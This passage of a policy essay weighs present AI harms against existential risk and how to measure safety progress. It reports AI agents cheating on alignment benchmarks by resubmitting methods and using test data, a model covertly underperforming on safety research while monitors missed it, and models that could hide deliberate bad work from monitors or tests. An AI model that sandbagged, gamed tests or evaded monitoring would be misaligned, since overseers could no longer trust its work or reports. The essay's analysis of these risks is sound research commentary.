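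| Child-safety lawsuits | Can compensate victims and change products | Little direct effect |
| Agreed limits on capability | Little effect on systems already in use | Could prevent or delay the most dangerous systems |

The measures at the top of the table help with both dangers only if people design them to. An incident database that accepts only reports of injury would miss a model that tried to disable its monitoring and failed. Similarly, an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures may miss both a product that harms teenagers and a model that hides what it can do. Along with its December 2026 deadline for outside auditors and internal safety teams, the White House set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards of internal control. Because an audit can be so narrow, those standards could matter more than the hiring.

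The lawsuits against OpenAI are mainly about people whom AI has already hurt. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. A large award might make every AI company more careful in general, but it would most directly encourage better age checks and safer conversations, which do little to control a superintelligent system.

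Limits on capability address future systems more than present harms. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Even a perfect agreement of this kind would leave today's chatbots unchanged. It would also harm living people if it delayed systems that would have cured diseases.

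In most of these cases, a government can pursue one policy without giving up another, apart from the money and time involved. But with open weights, a policy that reduces one danger can directly increase the other.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study its biases, and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to a foreign company. It also reduces the power of a few large companies, and Marcus considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness for a similar reason, because relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. But anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards, and a model that could help somebody make a pathogen would remain a danger for as long as people kept copies of it.

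People who care about present harms don't all support the open release of AI models, because fraudsters and makers of fake sexual images use open models too. Not everyone who fears extinction opposes open release, since concentrated power could also end in permanent tyranny. Caution makes sense because a company that delays release can still publish the model later, but it can't take the model back once it is published. It would therefore be reasonable to allow open release of models that add little to what criminals can already do, and to require outside tests before the release of the most capable ones. Waiting for those tests would set back researchers and small firms, and a test that took years would amount to a ban.

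### Separate treatment without separate institutions

The same inequality is a good reason to use different rules for the two kinds of danger. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its developer can correct it, and a court can order compensation. A regulator can even allow some failures and learn from them, which is how aviation got its checklists. Price points out that people can't learn by trial and error when a danger is new and the first failure could be the last. Safeguards against extinction therefore have to work without an earlier accident of that kind to learn from.

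Work on existential risk may need to start much earlier than work on present harms. A company can change a chatbot's age limits in weeks, whereas researchers might need many years to learn how to control a superintelligent system. A government that always dealt with the most urgent problem first might never begin that research.

Present harms and existential risk also affect different people, since present harms often fall on those who gain little from AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries can worry about existential risk while being ignorant of actual suffering, and cites misinformation that was spreading in Kenya before today's chatbots. People harmed now need complaint procedures and a right to compensation. Extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate, so companies have too little reason to prevent it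 even if the courts work perfectly. Governments would have to impose requirements in advance.

However, different rules don't require different institutions. Kasirzadeh thinks sudden catastrophes call for central control of advanced AI, somewhat like nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulating harms call for many specialised regulators who share what they find. She would combine the two, because separate systems leave gaps. An official responsible for children's safety might see a hundred conversations in which a model deceived its users, and never pass them to the people who study how deception could lead to loss of control over AI. An AI-assisted pandemic could fall under either system, and regulators in each might expect the other to handle it.

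Separate budgets would also fund some of the same work twice. *Mind the Gap!* observes that ethics and safety researchers are both trying to understand opaque systems, the former to make decisions transparent and the latter to interpret a model's inner workings. Both fields also study how people can supervise AI reliably. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in isolated groups can rediscover each other's ideas.

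If present harms and existential risk share a single budget, whichever is more prominent may absorb it. After a scandal, that would probably be a present harm, and after an alarming demonstration by a new model, it might be extinction. A legislature could guard against this by funding incident reporting, security and audits jointly, and reserving a minimum amount for work that helps with only one of the dangers, such as support for victims or research on controlling superintelligence. If Virginia licenses auditors, it could license the same firms to examine both dangers but require separate findings on each, so that a company couldn't use a good record with its users to excuse weak safeguards against losing control of its models.

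## How to measure progress on safety over each horizon

Auditors who report separately on present harms and existential risk will need different measures for the two. Present harms happen often enough to count, but the first existential catastrophe would be permanent, so auditors need another way to tell whether that risk is falling.

### Counting present harm

The total harm from an AI product over a year depends on three quantities:

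total harm = number of uses × incidents per use × average severity

An incident is an event in which the AI caused damage or contributed to it. The number of uses measures exposure, meaning the opportunities for an incident to happen. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 million medical questions a year, and one answer in a million puts somebody in hospital, for a total of 100 people a year. If the developer then halves the rate of harmful answers while use quadruples, the total will rise to 200, even though each answer is half as likely to cause harm.

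The rate is the better measure of the engineers' progress, but hospitals have to deal with the total. Neither number shows whether people are worse off. If the new users would otherwise have relied on websites as dangerous as the old chatbot, the same 400 million questions would have led to 400 patients, not 200.

Severity needs its own measure because it can change while the number of incidents stays the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 429 cyberattacks in the year covered by its 2025 review, one fewer than the year before, but the number above its upper severity thresholds rose by 50%, according to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*. The size of the increase also depends on the threshold used. Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that the number of "nationally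 significant" attacks doubled.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers take software that security testers use to probe clients' networks and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

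The NCSC's announcement contained no count, so nobody outside the agency can tell how large the rise was. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in software vulnerabilities that companies were finding, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The number of vulnerabilities found is an ambiguous measure. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix makes the software safer for people who install it, but a criminal with the same tools could have found the same flaws.

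Japan does publish a count. Companies there must report breaches of personal data, and Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission released these preliminary figures for breaches by unauthorised access in 2026:

| Month | Reports | Reports per day | Breaches affecting over 1 million people | Breaches of unknown size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
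| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

Breach reports arrived more than nine times as fast in October as in April, but the typical breach doesn't seem to have grown. Among breaches of known size, 3.7% of those reported in April affected more than a million people, compared with 3.5% in October.

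It is harder to say how much of the increase is due to AI. The Commission's table doesn't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that attackers are thought to have used AI in many of the breaches, but gives no percentage. At the spring rate, the Commission would have received about 90 reports in those 16 days, so about 740 were extra. One attack can lead to many reports, so this doesn't mean there were 740 attacks by AI. A company and the contractor that handles its data may also both report the same breach. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) says that an attack on one information service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October.

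The figures also exclude finance and telecommunications companies, which report to other ministries, and they record when the Commission received a report, not when the attack took place. Still, reported breaches rose very sharply. AI is a plausible cause, since the rise came just when British officials were seeing more AI-assisted attacks.

Investigators can sometimes do better by examining how a particular attack worked. Johnson reports one described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in. With almost no guidance, the AI agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. AI clearly did the work in that attack, but this doesn't show whether the organisation would have escaped without AI. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new,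 and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, so without it some would still have happened and others would not have been worth a criminal's time.

### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they are likely to include a chatbot that told a teenager to harm himself but miss an applicant who never learned that a program had rejected her. They usually don't measure exposure, such as how many people used a system. Many also leave out near misses, which may be the most informative incidents for anyone worried about loss of control.

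The number of entries also depends on how hard people look for incidents. Suppose a state has 1,000 serious incidents a year and its database records 10% of them. The state then makes reporting compulsory. Incidents fall to 800, but the database now records 30%, so the number of entries rises from 100 to 240. A newspaper could report that harm had more than doubled under the new law, when it had fallen by a fifth. A regulator could correct the total by investigating a random sample of companies or hospitals every year and counting the incidents they had failed to report.

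### Why waiting can't measure existential risk

Counting works for present harms because there are many of them. For an event that has never happened, the record can only rule out high rates. The usual 95% upper bound is the yearly risk r at which the chance of n quiet years in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At any higher rate, such a long quiet period would have been unlikely.

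Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year (the exact equation gives 3.6%). This isn't reassuring, because at 3.7% a year the chance of a nuclear war in the next 81 years would be about 95%. It would take about 300 years without a nuclear war to rule out even Hellman's estimate of 1% a year.

The record for AI is much shorter, at about four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The approximation is poor for so few years, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 53% a year. That bound applies only to the systems of those four years, and people mostly fear more capable ones.

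Waiting is equally useless for judging a policy. The imaginary law that halved a 1% yearly risk raised the chance of a quiet decade only from 90.4% to 95.1%. A legislator who initially gave the law a 50% chance of working, and otherwise expected it to do nothing, should raise that to only about 51% after a quiet decade.

Another difficulty is that only survivors can look at the record. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and another 1,000 with a risk of 3%. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets and 85 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. The history books on all of them contain no extinctions, so nobody can tell from the books alone which kind they live on. It seems more reasonable to treat survival as some evidence of low risk, since more than nine in ten of the surviving planets are the safer kind, than to treat it as no evidence at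 all. Still, the disagreement between these views is a good reason not to take much comfort from a quiet past. This problem matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave somebody to record it, than for extinction.

### Measuring something else

Since researchers can't observe the rate of existential catastrophe, they measure things that should affect it. The most common measure is a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left any way in, but both Astra models broke in. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result reflects the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public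 could get them to do.

Testers can also examine safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening meant to prevent biological misuse. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI, which within weeks supplied a new version that refused every such request. This is about as clear as progress on a dangerous capability gets, but nobody can say how much the fix lowered the chance of a pandemic.

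Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a researcher might pressure a model to state something it has elsewhere identified as false, and record how often it does.

A safety case combines such results into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model can't sabotage research without leaving traces, that a second model reads those traces, and that staff can shut the system down when the second model raises an alarm. Each step needs its own evidence, so an auditor can challenge the weakest one. This makes a safety case more useful than a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. But a case can look complete while resting on an untested assumption.

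### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

Engineers in other industries go further and set a numerical limit. For American airliners, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers check this by testing the parts and calculating the combined risk, because confirming it by observation would take too long. By the 3/n rule, it would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. If three independent systems would all have to fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in that hour, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion.

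The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a model's failures, unlike an aircraft part's, can depend on whether the monitor would catch them. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of tasks, and a monitor misses 1% of bad behaviour. If the two are independent, bad behaviour goes undetected in one task in 10,000. If the model behaves badly only when it detects that the monitor would miss it, the figure is one in 100.

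Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed limits on the risk from the most capable AI systems. At the time, leading companies had begun to set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and her co-authors thought this was more principled, because society cares about capabilities only for the harm they might lead to. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk was acceptable after seeing the estimate.

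Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to rely directly on a risk threshold, because estimates of AI risk are so poor. They recommend using one to decide where the capability thresholds should be. For example, suppose a government will accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance a year of an AI-assisted pandemic, and that ten groups a year would attempt one. A model without further safeguards could then give each group no more than about a one-in-100,000 chance of success. Biologists would have to judge how capable a model could be without exceeding that chance. Every step involves guesswork, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

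Britain's nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries that use two such limits, operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk from it is the same as humanity's, so one can apply the nuclear limits to the forecasts for this century that the Forecasting Research Institute collected. The concerned group's forecast is about 0.29% a year, some 29 times the upper limit. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% for the century is about one in 64,000 a year, which is between the two limits, so a nuclear operator with that risk would still have to look for affordable ways to lower it.

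Developers have mostly kept to capability thresholds. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, but under the agreement they could define that level by a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses models against "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The limits Altman and Brockman proposed also apply to capability, not to the likelihood of a disaster.

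### How far to trust the indicators

In August 2026, researchers published unusually good news about tests of alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them and used the scores to improve their next attempt. Each score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

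share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents because each person had up to eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

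Such measures can go wrong in at least two ways. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and credited a method only if it improved all of them. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others secretly used test data. If these agents had been improving a real product and nobody had checked, some of the reported progress would have been false.

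All ten failures already had tests that a computer could score. Much of the research that matters for existential risk has no such test, so somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI models are still poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human expert. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so 60% is only modest evidence of skill. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it.

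The expert judgments used for comparison have their own weaknesses. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Experts could also share a mistake, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee being right. But *rTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI agents. When asked to propose cheap experiments based on new papers, they were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them.

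More troublingly, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its own model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. An earlier model showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

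Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, explains why people had feared this behavior. If a misaligned model quietly spoils the research meant to align its successors, each generation can pass its faults on to the next. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that the model underperformed in order to make its successors unsafe. The drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. Whatever the motive, covert underperformance makes measurement less reliable, because a low score may mean that a model can't do something or that it didn't try. A safety case that relies on a monitor needs evidence that the monitor catches deliberate bad work, and the monitor in this case missed most of it.

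A safety test is less informative if dangerous models can hide their behaviour from it. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A model that passes then has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before the test. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test, so that it catches only 30% of them, a model that passes has a 3.9% chance of being dangerous, though the company would publish the same result.

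Better tests will take time, and AI may advance before they are ready. Geoffrey Irving warned in his October 2026 essay for TIME that answers to the most important questions about AI may come too late. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the same problem for governments: if they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be unprotected when the harm arrives. An imperfect indicator can still help if a government decides in advance what result would make it act, because otherwise every bad result can lead to an argument about the test.

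### A scorecard for an audit law

Suppose Virginia passes its audit law and wants to know in 2030 whether AI has become safer. In addition to counting incidents, the auditors run a test every year in which they secretly instruct each developer's model to do subtly bad work on 100 tasks, and count how often the developer's monitors notice. With invented figures, the state's scorecard might look like this:

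| Measure | 2028 | 2030 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 400 | 300 | One year |
| Uses of the audited models | 100 billion | 200 billion | One year |
| Serious incidents per billion uses | 4 | 1.5 | One year |
| Planted bad work that monitors caught | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | Until the next major model |
| Forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI | 0.1% to 20% | 0.1% to 20% | To 2100 |

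Present harm has fallen by a quarter even though use has doubled, so the rate of incidents per use has fallen by 62.5%. Over the same two years, the share of models' deliberate bad work that developers' monitors miss has risen from a fifth to a half, perhaps because newer models are better at hiding it. If the state averaged the improvement in the incident rate with the 37.5% decline in detection, it would report that AI had become 12.5% safer, even though developers had become much worse at catching deliberate bad work.

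The forecasts haven't changed, and their range is so wide that the effect of one state's law would hardly show. They belong on the scorecard as a reminder of how little anyone knows about the longer horizon, but a legislator shouldn't treat an unchanged forecast as proof that the law failed. The other lines on the scorecard don't show what the law achieved either. Developers release the same models in every state, so Virginia can't compare itself with a neighbour that has no audits. It would learn more from a list of faults that auditors found and developers then fixed, such as the fault SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

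Safety can also get worse in the short run while improving in the long run. Johnson reports that American policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to result partly from the rush to patch vulnerabilities that AI had found. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires so dangerous. A state that required companies to patch quickly might see more outages in the first year but have far fewer weak systems five years later. If the legislature measured only the first year, it would probably repeal the rule.
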